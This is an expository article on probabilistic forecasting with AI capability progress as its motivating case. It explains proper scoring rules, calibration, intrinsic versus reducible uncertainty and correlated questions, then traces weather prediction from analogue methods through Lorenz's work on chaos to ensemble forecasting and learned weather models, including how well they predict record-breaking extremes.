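# Probabilistic forecasting of AI capability progress under intrinsic uncertainty

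## What a probability forecast says and how it is scored

Probabilistic forecasting assigns a probability to every possible outcome instead of naming only the one the forecaster expects. Meteorologists developed much of the method, since they issue forecasts every day and soon learn whether it rained. Economists adopted it too. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) cites the Bank of England's inflation reports, which gave a distribution of future inflation rates. The method is harder to apply to AI because there are few outcomes, they often arrive years after the forecast, and people disagree about whether they have arrived.

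People most want to know when AI will be able to do X, but X is often hard to define. Sempere, in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, reports that a fellow forecaster counted at least five working definitions of "human-level AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly a system as capable as a person across the board). Forecasters usually get round this by tying X to a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with an agreed way of marking the answers. They can then ask "When will a model score 90% on this benchmark?", and two people can check the answer. Forecasts also often involve training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) gives the example of a company that wants to estimate how accurate a model will be before it is trained, based on the compute the company might use.

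Suppose everyone agrees on X, a forecaster answers "2031", and the event comes in 2033. There is no way to tell whether the forecast was good, because a single year doesn't show how uncertain the forecaster was. Someone who would have bet heavily on 2030 to 2032 could give that answer, and being two years off would then be a bad miss. Someone who thought anything from 2027 to 2045 was possible could also answer "2031" as a rough middle, and for them the same error would be a fine result.

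A scorer can still measure a single-date forecast's error in years, but the best date to state then depends on the scoring rule. It is the median of the forecaster's probability distribution under absolute error, the mean under squared error, and the single most likely year if only an exact match earns credit. These dates can be years apart when the distribution has a long tail of late dates. Whichever date the forecaster states, the probabilities behind it stay hidden, so no one can test them against what happens. A probability forecast such as "25% by 2028, 50% by 2030, 75% by 2032" makes them explicit.

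### Uncertainty that more study removes, and uncertainty that it leaves

Some of the spread in such a forecast arises because the forecaster doesn't know the system's present state, its parameters, or the rules it follows. This uncertainty is called reducible because more evidence could shrink it. Intrinsic uncertainty is what would remain even with a perfect model and the most precise measurements achievable.

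AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has a neat illustration of the intrinsic kind: a simplified game of pinball. Three round disks stand in a triangle on a flat, frictionless table, and a ball bounces between them without losing speed. Take two paths that strike a disk a tiny distance apart. The disk is curved, so they leave at slightly different angles, and they drift further apart on the way to the next disk. If the disks have radius R and stand a distance L apart, the geometry multiplies the gap by at least 2L/R at each bounce. With R = 2 cm and L = 5 cm, that is a factor of five:

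error after N bounces ≥ 5^N × starting error

An initial error of 10⁻¹⁰ metres, about the width of an atom, grows to 2.4 cm after 12 bounces. That is more than the radius of a disk, so if one path hits the next disk dead centre, the other misses it.

The rules in this example are simple and fully known, so better reasoning doesn't improve the forecast. A better camera does, but only slightly. Measuring the ball's position a million times more precisely, to the width of an atom instead of a tenth of a millimetre, extends the forecast by fewer than nine bounces. Quantum mechanics limits further improvement, because fixing the ball's position more tightly makes its velocity less certain.

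Whether uncertainty is reducible or intrinsic depends on what people can measure in practice. An observer whose camera is accurate to a tenth of a millimetre can no longer predict the ball's path by the fourth bounce. That uncertainty is reducible if a better camera is available, but intrinsic for all practical purposes if no one can build one, even though physics would allow it. No one can predict the thirteenth bounce, whatever camera they use.

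AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) points out that statistical prediction often remains possible when exact prediction fails. For example, past averages still give some information about the weather on a day too distant for a detailed forecast. Weather services also run a model many times from slightly different starting points, which is called an ensemble, and use the spread of the results as the forecast distribution.

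Any estimate of how much uncertainty about AI progress is intrinsic is a judgement, and probably a shaky one, because no one has equations for AI research that compare with the geometry of three disks. The same AI Impacts page describes signs of chaos in brains and suggests there may be some in markets, but it says chaos is hard to prove in systems with so many interacting parts. Some of the uncertainty is clearly reducible, such as an outsider's uncertainty about the abilities of a model that its developer tested last month.

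Climate scientists have quantified this kind of split. In *The Potential to Narrow Uncertainty in Regional Climate Predictions*, Hawkins and Sutton (2009) divided the spread in temperature projections from 15 global climate models under three emissions scenarios into three sources. Internal variability is the natural fluctuation that would occur without any human influence. Model uncertainty arises because models respond differently to the same greenhouse gases. Scenario uncertainty arises because future human emissions are unknown.

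The importance of each source of uncertainty depends on how far ahead the forecast looks. For the coming decade, internal variability made up 40% to 60% of the uncertainty about temperature in most regions. Four decades ahead, the choice of model was the main source almost everywhere, and by the ninth decade the emissions scenario was the main source in much of the world. Relative to the warming since 2000, uncertainty in the global average was smallest about 40 years ahead. It falls until then because internal variability stays the same size while the warming grows, and rises afterwards because the emissions scenarios diverge.

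The three sources also differ in how far research can reduce them. Better theory and observations can reduce model uncertainty at any forecast range. Measurements of the ocean's present state can reduce the uncertainty from internal variability for about a decade, before chaos erases the benefit. Climate science cannot determine how much people will decide to emit. Hawkins and Sutton acknowledge that their 15 models were simply the ones available and did not seem to cover the full range that the observations allow, so the spread between models can understate how wrong all of them might be.

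Each source has a rough counterpart in AI, by analogy only:

- For internal variability, the luck of timing. A training run fails, a team finds a method this spring instead of next, a release slips by a quarter.
- For the choice of model, the choice between accounts of progress. A forecaster who continues a straight line and one who assumes that AI will speed up its own research can start from the same data and end up far apart.
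- For emissions, decisions about money and rules, including any deliberate slowdown.

Forecasters often handle the last of these with a conditional forecast, which applies only if a stated condition is met. The climate percentages do not apply to AI, and the analogy fails in at least one respect. The climate responds so slowly that all three emissions scenarios gave nearly the same temperatures until about 2025, whereas a decision to stop a training run changes which models exist that same year.

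### Calibration and sharpness

Calibration and sharpness both matter in a forecast, and it is easy to have one without the other. Forecasts are calibrated when their stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 70% of events given a 70% probability happen. Sharpness is how narrow or decisive a forecast is, regardless of the outcome.

Early probability forecasts of rain were sharp enough but badly calibrated. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, tabulated 85 of them. When the forecasters gave rain a probability of 80% or more, it rained about half the time. They could tell wetter occasions from drier ones, but their probabilities were far too high.

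The opposite failure is harder to spot. Gneiting and colleagues simulated four forecasters over 10,000 rounds. In each round, a computer drew a number representing the state of the atmosphere, then drew the outcome from a bell curve centered on that number with a standard deviation of 1. An ideal forecaster knew the state and gave the correct curve. A "climatological" forecaster ignored the state and repeated the long-run distribution, which had a standard deviation of about 1.4. The other two had biases that changed from round to round. The standard check measures how often outcomes fall below a forecast's 10% mark, its 20% mark and so on, and all four forecasters looked essentially perfect on it.

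So calibration alone cannot distinguish an informed forecaster from an uninformed one. Gneiting and colleagues propose looking for the sharpest forecast among the calibrated ones. Calibration has to come first because anyone can make a sharp forecast, such as "March 2031, give or take a week", without evidence for it.

### Scoring a yes-or-no question

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. For a yes-or-no event, write p for the stated probability and y for the outcome, with y = 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The Brier score over N forecasts is the average squared gap:

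Brier score = (1/N) Σ (p − y)²

Lower is better, 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. (Brier himself added up the squared gaps for "rain" and for "no rain", so his figures run from 0 to 2 and are twice the modern ones.) The logarithmic score looks only at the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

logarithmic score = −ln(probability given to the actual outcome)

It is also 0 for a perfect forecast, but it has no upper limit. A forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty.

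Suppose a forecaster gives the same probability to each of ten events, and seven of them happen. At 70%, seven forecasts miss by 0.3 and three miss by 0.7, so the mean Brier score is (7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49)/10 = 0.21. At 50%, every forecast misses by 0.5 and the score is 0.25. At 90%, the score is (7 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.81)/10 = 0.25, no better than at 50%, even though most of the events happened. The logarithmic score separates the 50% and 90% forecasts, at 0.69 and 0.76, and is 0.61 for the 70% forecast. It penalizes confident mistakes more heavily than the Brier score does, so scorers should choose the rule before they see the results.

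Brier's own example is the mirror image, with ten forecasts and rain on three of the ten occasions. A constant 30% forecast of rain would have scored 0.42 on his scale, or 0.21 on the modern one. The actual forecasts scored 0.19 on his scale, less than half as much.

Both rules are proper scoring rules, meaning that a forecaster optimises them, on average, only by stating the probabilities they believe. For the Brier score a line of algebra is enough to show it. Suppose that someone believes q and states p. By their own lights the event happens with probability q, so the score they expect is

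q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster cannot change the term q(1 − q). The term (p − q)² is the penalty for stating a probability other than the one they believe, and it is zero only when p = q. Someone who believes 70% but says 90% to sound decisive adds 0.04 to their expected score, which is the difference between 0.21 and 0.25 above.

Some scores that seem just as natural as the squared one reward forecasters for overstating their confidence. If the penalty is the absolute difference between p and y, a forecaster who believes 70% expects a penalty of 0.42 for saying 70% but only 0.30 for saying 100%. Rounding to 0% or 100% always minimizes the expected penalty under this rule. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, show that the corresponding linear score for continuous quantities has the same flaw, "despite its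 intuitive appeal". They call a rule proper if no other statement beats the honest one on average, and strictly proper if every other statement does worse.

Brier complained that weather forecasters found it easier to study the verification formula than the weather, and he wanted a score that gave them no reason to study the formula. His score achieves this for a forecaster working alone. Sempere observes that in a tournament, such scores can still discourage forecasters from sharing what they know, because helping a rival hurts their own standing.

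### What goes into a Brier score

A single average hides why a forecaster did well or badly. In *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973), the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Sort the forecasts by the probability stated. Say the forecaster used the value pₖ on nₖ occasions, and on those occasions the event happened with frequency fₖ; over all N forecasts it happened with frequency f. Then

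reliability = Σ (nₖ/N)(fₖ − pₖ)²

resolution = Σ (nₖ/N)(fₖ − f)²

uncertainty = f(1 − f)

Reliability measures miscalibration, so a low value is good despite the name. Resolution measures how well the forecaster told likely events from unlikely ones, and higher resolution lowers the score. Uncertainty depends only on how often the event happened.

The three constant forecasters above have no resolution. A fourth forecaster tries to tell the ten events apart, giving 90% to six events, all of which happen, and 20% to the other four, one of which happens.

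| Forecast | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% every time | 0.04 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| 70% every time | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 90% every time | 0.04 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| 90% for six, 20% for four | 0.007 | 0.135 | 0.21 | 0.082 |

The fourth forecaster is slightly miscalibrated but has the best score by a wide margin. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, makes the numbers easier to see by replacing each stated probability with the observed frequency, here 100% for the six and 25% for the four. This lowers the score from 0.082 to 0.075, and the drop of 0.007 is the reliability term. The resolution term is the difference between 0.075 and 0.21, the score for always forecasting the base rate.

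Resolution is harder to achieve than reliability. The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert note that a statistician can correct poor reliability after the fact by relabelling the probabilities, but that no relabelling creates resolution. If a forecaster always says 90% when the truth is 70%, the forecasts are useful once corrected, but no correction can make forecasts useful if they give every event the same probability.

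Murphy's "uncertainty" term measures how hard a set of questions is for someone who knows only the base rate, not how intrinsically uncertain the events are. If seven of ten events happen, the term is 0.21 whether the outcomes were coin tosses or already printed in a public timetable. Because question sets differ in this difficulty, a raw score means little on its own. Sempere mentions a study in which experts forecast slow-moving features of world politics 25 years ahead and got a Brier score of 0.07, which he finds "isn't terrible". If that figure is on the 0-to-1 scale, a constant forecast of 8% would score about the same on any set of questions where 8% of the events happen. The score alone doesn't show whether the experts knew a great deal or only that borders seldom move. For the same reason, Gneiting and Raftery warn against comparing forecasters who answered different questions.

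The base rate can also be too easy to beat when the quantity being forecast has a trend. Siegert scored forecasts of 27 European summers by their error in degrees, so lower scores were better. The forecasts scored 0.138, compared with 0.22 for a constant distribution based on past summers. But summers had been getting warmer, and a simple rule that started from last year's temperature scored 0.18, which cut the forecasts' advantage by about half. Almost everything that people measure in AI has a trend, so the fair comparison there is trend extrapolation, which continues a curve fitted to past data without modeling what produces it.

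### Scoring a date

A forecast of a date is really a long series of yes-or-no forecasts. Will it happen by the start of 2028? By 2029? Write F(t) for the stated probability that the event has happened by time t, and x for the time at which it does happen. At each t, the squared gap between F(t) and the truth is a Brier score. Add these up over all dates and the result is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, which *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) traces to Matheson and Winkler in 1976:

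CRPS = ∫ (F(t) − 1{t ≥ x})² dt

The symbol 1{t ≥ x} equals 0 before the event and 1 from then on. The CRPS is proper and is measured in the units of the forecast, here years. For a single date it reduces to the absolute error, so a forecast of 2031 scores 2 if the event happens in 2033. A date and a distribution can therefore be compared on the same scale.

Go back to the forecast of 25% by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2032, and complete it with 100% by 2034. To keep the sums simple, let the probability jump at the start of each of those years and stay flat in between. If the event comes at the start of 2033, the squared gaps are:

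- 0.25² for the two years from 2028, which adds 0.125
- 0.5² for the two years from 2030, which adds 0.5
- 0.75² for the year 2032, which adds 0.5625
- (0.75 − 1)² for the year 2033, which adds 0.0625

The total is 1.25 years, compared with 2 years for the person who just said 2031. Had the event come at the start of 2031, the single date would have scored a perfect 0 and the distribution 0.75. Spreading the probability limits the penalty for being wrong, but gives a worse score than a confident guess that turns out right.

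Gneiting and Raftery examine another flawed scoring formula, which adds the squared error of the forecast's average to the forecast's variance. Forecasters can expect their best score under it by hiding all their doubt and stating a single date, even though the formula seems to penalize both inaccuracy and vagueness.

Many AI questions are still open when people want to know who is ahead. The scorer can then stop the sum at today's date T. The event hasn't happened, so the truth has been 0 all along and the score so far is

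∫ F(t)² dt, taken up to T

In the example, with no event by the start of 2032, the distribution has accumulated a penalty of 0.125 + 0.5 = 0.625 years. A point forecast of 2029 has accumulated 3 years. A point forecast of 2040 has accumulated none, but it has not yet been tested. For a question still open at time T, the logarithmic penalty is −ln(1 − F(T)), where 1 − F(T) is the probability the forecaster gave to the event not having happened by then.

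Stopping at T is a special case of a more general score. *Weighted scoring rules*, a manual page for the scoringrules statistics library, describes how Matheson and Winkler allowed a weight on each threshold. Here the weight is one before T and zero after. The score remains proper for the forecast for dates up to T, but it ignores later dates. If T is 2032, two forecasters who agree until then and differ afterwards get the same score.

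Scorers must fix T in advance, because someone who chooses it later can choose which forecaster wins. They must also include questions that are still open. Leaving these out keeps only the events that came early, which makes people who forecast early dates look better than they are.

### How much a surprise proves

Events that a well-calibrated forecaster puts at 10% should happen about one time in ten. When one does happen, that alone doesn't show the forecaster was wrong, though critics tend to say it does. Someone who makes ten independent, perfectly calibrated forecasts at 90% has a 65% chance of at least one miss.

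When an event happens, comparing a forecast with a rival's is more useful than judging it alone. Suppose the first forecaster gave the event 10% and the rival gave it 30%. A reader who had trusted both equally should now favour the rival by three to one, because the rival gave the event three times the probability. A reader who had good reason to trust the first forecaster nine times as much as the rival would still trust the first three times as much. A single occurrence can refute a forecast outright only if the forecast was 0%.

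Ten events are also too few to rank the three forecasters reliably, and the ranking in the worked example could easily be luck. The constant 70% forecast beat the constant 50%, but a fair coin gives seven or more heads in ten tosses about 17% of the time. If each event had a 90% chance, seven or fewer would happen about 7% of the time. Track records are even less reliable for very rare events. Sempere notes that someone who gives a catastrophe a 2% chance each year can have a worse record than someone who says roughly 0%.

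The usual remedy is to ask more questions, but this works less well for AI because the outcomes can share a cause, so the questions are not independent tests. Suppose there are twenty questions, each about whether models will pass a given mark on a different benchmark by the end of the year. Most will resolve "yes" if one laboratory releases an unusually strong model in the autumn, and "no" if the release slips to January.

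Statisticians have a simple formula for the damage. If n results are equally variable and every pair has correlation ρ, their average is only as informative as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent results. For twenty questions with a correlation of 0.2, that is about four. With a correlation of 0.5 it is 1.9. Asking more of the same hardly helps, because the formula levels off at 1/ρ, so at a correlation of 0.5 a thousand questions would still be worth no more than two.

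The same arithmetic shows how much a good forecaster's results can vary. If all twenty events have a true probability of 70% and are independent, the number that happen will usually be within about two of fourteen. If the correlation between them is 0.5, the typical deviation is more than six, so it would be unremarkable for eight or all twenty to happen. A reader who assumed independence would think the forecaster had done very badly if eight happened and had been far too timid if all twenty did.

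Honest probabilities still get the best proper score on average even when the questions are correlated, but a verdict based on those scores is noisier. Evaluators of repeated forecasts add tests for independence to their calibration checks, as Gneiting and colleagues describe, but those tests need a long run of outcomes. With AI, a reader more often has to ask what the questions have in common. If one forecaster expects fast progress, another expects slow progress, and both answer all twenty questions accordingly, they have made something close to a single bet on the pace of AI that year.

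## Weather: from matching past patterns to simulating the atmosphere

In 1900, weather forecasters worked largely from memory and files of old maps. When the current pressure map resembled one from an earlier year, they used the weather that had followed the earlier map as a guide to the next day's weather. Meteorologists call the earlier map an analogue. The American meteorologist Cleveland Abbe admitted in 1901 that his profession's predictions "merely represent the direct teachings of experience", with hardly any physics in them. *The First Compute Arms Race* (Yang, 2025), a history of early computer forecasting, describes forecasters still relying mainly on expert judgement during the Second World War.

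Analogue forecasting is attractive because the forecaster doesn't need to know why the weather changes. Trend extrapolation has the same appeal. But analogue forecasting requires an archive that contains a close match to the current weather, and for a long time no one had measured how often one exists.

### Computing the weather from physics

In 1904, the Norwegian physicist Vilhelm Bjerknes proposed instead to compute future weather from sufficiently accurate knowledge of the atmosphere's current state and of the laws that turn one state into the next. He counted seven unknowns at every point (three components of wind, plus pressure, temperature, density and humidity) and had seven equations from physics to solve for them. Today this would count as a dynamic model, one that computes the future from rules for how the parts of a system change one another. The weak part of the plan was measurement.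 Weather services had stations only on land and at ground level, so they knew little about the air over the oceans or higher up.

In 1922, the English scientist Lewis Fry Richardson published an example forecast he had calculated by hand. For a past day, 20 May 1910, he computed how much the surface pressure at a spot in Germany would change in six hours. He got a rise of 145 hectopascals, but the actual pressure barely changed. Even the difference in pressure between a deep storm and a strong high is usually smaller than that.

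Neither hand calculation nor long time steps explains the failure well, though Yang blames both. The meteorologist Peter Lynch repeated the calculation on a computer and got almost the same wildly wrong answer, as he describes in *The Emergence of Numerical Weather Prediction* (2006), so Richardson's arithmetic was sound. Long steps can make errors grow out of control, but only over many steps, and Richardson took just one.

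The error came from the starting data. Outside the tropics, the force from pressure differences and the deflection from the Earth's rotation nearly cancel, so the wind blows almost along the lines of equal pressure. Richardson's winds and pressures came from separate, imperfect measurements and did not balance in this way. When he put them into his equations, the mismatch produced a false build-up of air.

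Small errors in measured wind can produce a large false change in forecast surface pressure. Surface pressure is the weight of the air overhead, about 1,000 hectopascals. Suppose a column of air is 150 km wide, and measurement error makes the wind entering one side 1 metre per second faster than the wind leaving the other, at every height. The calculated column then gains 1/150,000 of its air every second, which over six hours adds 14%, or roughly 145 hectopascals. When Lynch smoothed the starting data to restore the balance, the same equations gave a change of about 1 hectopascal.

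Even a correct method would have been useless at Richardson's speed. He needed most of six weeks to draw up his forms and compute two columns of atmosphere. He imagined a hall where 64,000 people would calculate together to keep up with the weather.

Jule Charney, Ragnar Fjørtoft and John von Neumann got round both problems in 1950. They had a fast machine, the American army's ENIAC computer, and they chose a much simpler equation. It follows the spin of the air at one level in the middle of the atmosphere:

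d(ζ + f)/dt = 0

Here ζ is the air's spin relative to the ground, and f is the spin it gets from the Earth's rotation. In this equation, the sum of the two stays constant as a parcel of air moves. The equation leaves out the fast waves that unbalanced data had set off in Richardson's calculation, so the same kind of measurement error distorted the forecast far less.

The team worked for 33 days and nights, and a 24-hour forecast took about 24 hours to compute. Shenolikar, Ruti and Chung note in Eos (2025) that a forecast for tomorrow is no use if it takes 36 hours to make. But the results were surprisingly good, and the team thought that better handling of the punched cards alone could halve the time.

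Some of this was luck. The simple equation assumes that the density of the air depends only on its pressure, which, according to Yang, was closer to the truth over the eastern United States than over Britain. The early promise helped win support for daily computer forecasts in the United States. Sweden was the first to produce them, in 1954, during a military exercise with 45,000 troops, and they were much better than forecasts made by human judgement. A joint American civilian and military unit followed in 1955, with disappointing early results. It had chosen to issue forecasts every day instead of perfecting its tools first, so its failures showed up quickly. Its accuracy scores began to improve in 1958, and by 1960 its forecasts were starting to beat those of human forecasters.

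Britain's Met Office announced its computer forecasts at a press conference in November 1965. That day's forecast was excellent, but it was also the best one for several months, which illustrates why the long record mattered more than any single day.

### Lorenz and the growth of errors

In 1961 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz repeated part of a run of a simple weather model. He typed in the numbers from a printout, which gave three decimal places where the computer had used six. The new run followed the old one for a while and then diverged from it completely.

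He looked for the simplest system that would behave like this, and published it in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow* (1963). It describes a layer of fluid heated from below:

dx/dt = σ(y − x)

dy/dt = x(ρ − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − βz

The variable x measures how fast the fluid turns over, y is the temperature difference between rising and sinking fluid, and z is how far the temperature profile departs from a straight line. Lorenz used σ = 10, ρ = 28 and β = 8/3. The equations contain no randomness, yet the gap between two runs that start from nearly identical values doubles on average about every 0.77 units of the model's time.

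Two runs that start one millionth apart differ by 10, about as much as the variables themselves swing, after about 18 time units. Starting them one billionth apart delays this by only 7.6 units. The arithmetic is the same as for the pinball table, although this system has no disks to bounce off.

After that point, a forecaster can still predict the share of time that x spends in a given range, though not its value at a given moment, because every run ends up tracing the same two-lobed shape.

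Three equations for a heated fluid don't show how fast errors grow in the real atmosphere, so Lorenz went back to the old analogue idea. If two real weather maps from different years look alike, one can treat the second as the first plus a small error and measure how quickly the two diverge. In *Atmospheric Predictability as Revealed by Naturally Occurring Analogues* (1969), he compared five years of twice-daily pressure-height maps at three levels, on a grid of 1,003 points over the Northern Hemisphere, pairing only maps from the same time of year.

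He found plenty of mediocre matches but no good ones. The differences between the closest pairs doubled in about eight days. Larger differences grew more slowly, since two maps can't become more different than a random pair. Extrapolating to smaller differences, he estimated that a very small error would double in about two and a half days.

The search also showed the limits of analogue forecasting on this scale. Lorenz found no close match in five years of data, and he thought that searching every upper-air record then in existence would probably not produce one either. Huug van den Dool later estimated in *Searching for Analogues, How Long Must We Wait?* (1994) that finding two maps of the whole hemisphere that agree to within measurement error would require an archive of around 10³⁰ years. Matches over a small region are much easier to find, and forecasters still use them.

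### What a better measurement buys

Let E₀ be the error in the starting state, E the error at which a forecast becomes useless, and D the doubling time. The useful range of the forecast is then

range = D × log₂(E/E₀)

Take Lorenz's estimate of two and a half days for D.

| Starting error, as a share of the useless level | Useful range |
|---|---|
| 1/16 | 10 days |
| 1/32 | 12.5 days |
| 1/256 | 20 days |
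| 1/4,096 | 30 days |

Halving the starting error extends the forecast range by one doubling time, whatever the range was before. Extending it from 10 days to 20 requires measurements 16 times as accurate, and extending it from 10 to 30 requires measurements 256 times as accurate.

According to the formula, each halving of the initial error would add two and a half days to the forecast, without limit. Lorenz argued in a second 1969 paper, *The Predictability of a Flow Which Possesses Many Scales of Motion*, that the real atmosphere does impose a limit, because errors in small features double much faster than errors in large ones. A tiny error spoils the forecast of a single cloud within an hour, errors in the clouds then spoil the forecast of a storm, and errors in the storm spoil the forecast of the larger pattern around it. Better instruments confine the initial error to smaller features,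 where it grows faster, so each improvement extends the forecast by less than the last.

Some invented figures show how this adds up. Suppose an error needs five days to spread to the largest weather patterns from patterns half their size. In the kind of turbulence that Lorenz assumed, the step below that takes 0.63 times as long, the next 0.63 times as long again, and so on:

5 + 3.15 + 1.98 + … = 13.5 days

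The sum never passes 13.5 days, however many steps come first. The forecast lasts 12.2 days if the observations are perfect down to features 1/32 the size of the largest, and 13.4 days if they are perfect down to 1/1,024. Observing all the smaller features perfectly would add about three more hours.

Lorenz calculated that individual clouds could be predicted about an hour ahead, ordinary weather systems a few days and the largest patterns a few weeks. These limits depend on an assumption about how much energy the small motions carry. If the energy falls off quickly enough towards smaller sizes, the time errors take to spread from one size to the next stops getting shorter, and there is no fixed limit to prediction. Lorenz offered the limit as a hypothesis, but later experiments support it. Fuqing Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?*,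 ran much finer global models from nearly identical starting states. They found that forecasts at the time were useful to about 10 days ahead and that a tenfold cut in the starting error would add up to five more days, or about a day and a half per halving.

Unlike most forecasters, meteorologists can estimate how much of their uncertainty is intrinsic, because they have a model of the atmosphere good enough to experiment on.

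### How an ensemble forecast works

If small errors are unavoidable and grow, it makes sense to forecast how they will grow, which is the purpose of an ensemble.

The weather service first estimates the present state, a step called data assimilation. Observations never cover every point of the model's grid, so the service begins with its own previous forecast for the current hour and corrects it towards the new observations. It gives more weight to whichever is more accurate. Suppose the earlier forecast gives 10°C with a typical error of 2°, and a thermometer reads 13°C with a typical error of 1°. The weight on the thermometer's correction is

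2² / (2² + 1²) = 0.8

The estimate is then 10 + 0.8 × 3 = 12.4°C, and its typical error is about 0.9°, smaller than the error of either source alone. A real system does this for very many values at once. It also spreads each correction to nearby places and related quantities, so a wind reading can change the pressure estimate. This largely prevents the imbalance that ruined Richardson's forecast.

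Next, the service creates several dozen versions of this state, each altered by an amount consistent with the measurements. Fifty random alterations would mostly miss the few patterns of error that grow quickly, so the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) searched for the alterations that would grow fastest over the next two days. It also varies the model's rules a little, because the model is imperfect too.

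The service runs the model from each starting state and counts. If 15 of 50 runs put tomorrow's temperature above 30°C, the raw probability is 30%. That number is only as good as the ensemble, so many services correct it with past results. A common method keeps two numbers from the ensemble, its mean m and its variance s², and replaces them with

corrected mean = a + b·m

corrected variance = γ + δ·s²

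Statisticians fit a, b, γ and δ for each place by comparing past forecasts with the weather that followed. They often add seasonal terms to the mean.

The last step is to check the probabilities against outcomes. If an ensemble of 50 runs is calibrated, the real temperature should be higher than every run about once in 51 times. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) reports that, for land temperatures in 2022, the spread of ECMWF's ensemble was only 65% to 70% of its typical error at short range, rising to about 88% five days ahead. The raw ensemble was therefore still overconfident after thirty years of development, but ECMWF can correct for this because it can measure the overconfidence.

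ECMWF and the American weather service began running ensembles routinely in late 1992. *The Quiet Revolution of Numerical Weather Prediction* (Peter Bauer, Alan Thorpe and Gilbert Brunet, 2015) reports that forecasts three to ten days ahead had improved by about one day per decade, so a six-day forecast in 2015 was as accurate as a five-day forecast in 2005. Southern Hemisphere forecasts used to be much worse than Northern Hemisphere ones because the south has fewer stations, but they nearly caught up once satellites supplied the missing observations.

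Forecasts gained only one day of range per decade while computing power grew exponentially. This is roughly what the doubling formula implies, since steady gains in range require the error to keep shrinking by a constant factor. The formula explains the steady pace but not all of its causes, because the improvement came from better models as well as better starting states.

### Models that learn from the archive

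Since about 2022, neural networks trained on past weather have matched or beaten the physical models on many scores. This looks like a return to pattern matching, and in part it is. The networks learn from a reanalysis, a reconstruction of several decades of past weather on a regular grid. But they don't search the archive for a similar map. They learn how the atmosphere changes over a short step, usually 6 to 12 hours, and then apply the result again and again:

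next state = current state + learned change

A learned model can therefore combine a front from one place in its training data with a high-pressure system from another, without needing a past weather map that matches the whole current one. It learns its rules from past data, but it calculates future weather from the current state of the atmosphere, as Bjerknes wanted.

GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model that gives a single forecast, beat ECMWF's best single physical run on over 90% of 1,380 measures. Its successor GenCast, which produces an ensemble, beat ECMWF's physical ensemble on 97.2% of 1,320 measures and takes eight minutes to produce a 15-day forecast. ECMWF reports that its own learned model, AIFS, is up to 20% better than its physical model at predicting the tracks of tropical cyclones. Lee (2026), whose Korean survey *AI 기상예측 모델, 슈퍼컴퓨터 예보를 넘어섰나* collects these results, points out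 that they come from the models' developers. Lee also reports that in December 2025 the American weather service put into daily use a learned model that needs 0.3% of the computing resources of the physical one.

Wessel and colleagues, most of them at Leipzig University, independently checked forecasts of land temperatures using the continuous ranked probability score. Three days ahead, the operational version of GenCast improved on ECMWF's raw ensemble by 17%, and the newer WeatherNext 2 by 25%. The simple statistical correction described above improved the raw ensemble by 14%. Fixing biases and spread, which meteorologists already knew how to do, therefore explains much of GenCast's lead over the raw ensemble, but WeatherNext 2's lead was too large to explain this way.

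WeatherNext 2's developers trained it on the same score. Earlier networks minimized squared error, so they learned to forecast the average of the possible futures. If a storm might pass to the north or to the south, that average is a weak storm spread over both paths, which no real atmosphere would produce. A network trained on a proper score for distributions has to represent both possible paths to score well.

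These learned models still depend on physical ones, as *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate* (Beucler, Neelin and colleagues, 2026) explains. They train on reanalysis, which comes from running a physical model over old observations. Their starting states usually come from data assimilation with a physical model, and for forecasts several weeks ahead they often take physical forecasts as inputs. Some newer systems forecast directly from observations, but even those use observational products that rely on physical modeling. Any decline in the quality of the physical models would therefore eventually affect the learned ones.

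Beucler and colleagues note that some learned models also misrepresent chaos, because small differences in the starting state don't grow as they would in the real atmosphere. An ensemble that varied only the starting state would then be far too narrow, so developers feed random numbers into the model to create the spread. This flaw also makes these models a doubtful test of Lorenz's ceiling. Studies have found that some learned models can forecast beyond two weeks from specially optimized starting states, but a model in which errors barely grow might do this even if the real atmosphere has a ceiling.

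### Do learned models fail on record-breaking weather?

Models that learn from past weather might do worst on weather with no precedent. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues tested this in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2026; preprint August 2025). They collected heat, cold and wind records set in 2018 and 2020, measured against the weather since 1979. According to Physics World, the 2020 set contained 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. ECMWF's single high-resolution physical run, HRES, forecast these events better than leading learned models, including GraphCast and Pangu-Weather.

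Lead researcher Zhongwei Zhang explains in the University of Geneva's *AI falls short in predicting weather extremes* that the networks, trained on data from 1979 to 2017, tend to stay within the range of that data, "as if they had an implicit ceiling". The equations of physics are not limited to that range.

Zhang then helped to write a paper that complicates the result. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, compared HRES with three learned models on the records of 2022. They counted the records that each model missed, and also the records that it forecast and that never came. Their rates for heat, converted into counts per 100 records that really occurred and rounded, are:

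| Model | Records forecast | Correct | False alarms | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physical) | 152 | 53 | 99 | 47 |
| GraphCast | 60 | 30 | 30 | 70 |
| Aurora | 38 | 27 | 11 | 73 |
| Pangu-Weather | 37 | 18 | 18 | 82 |

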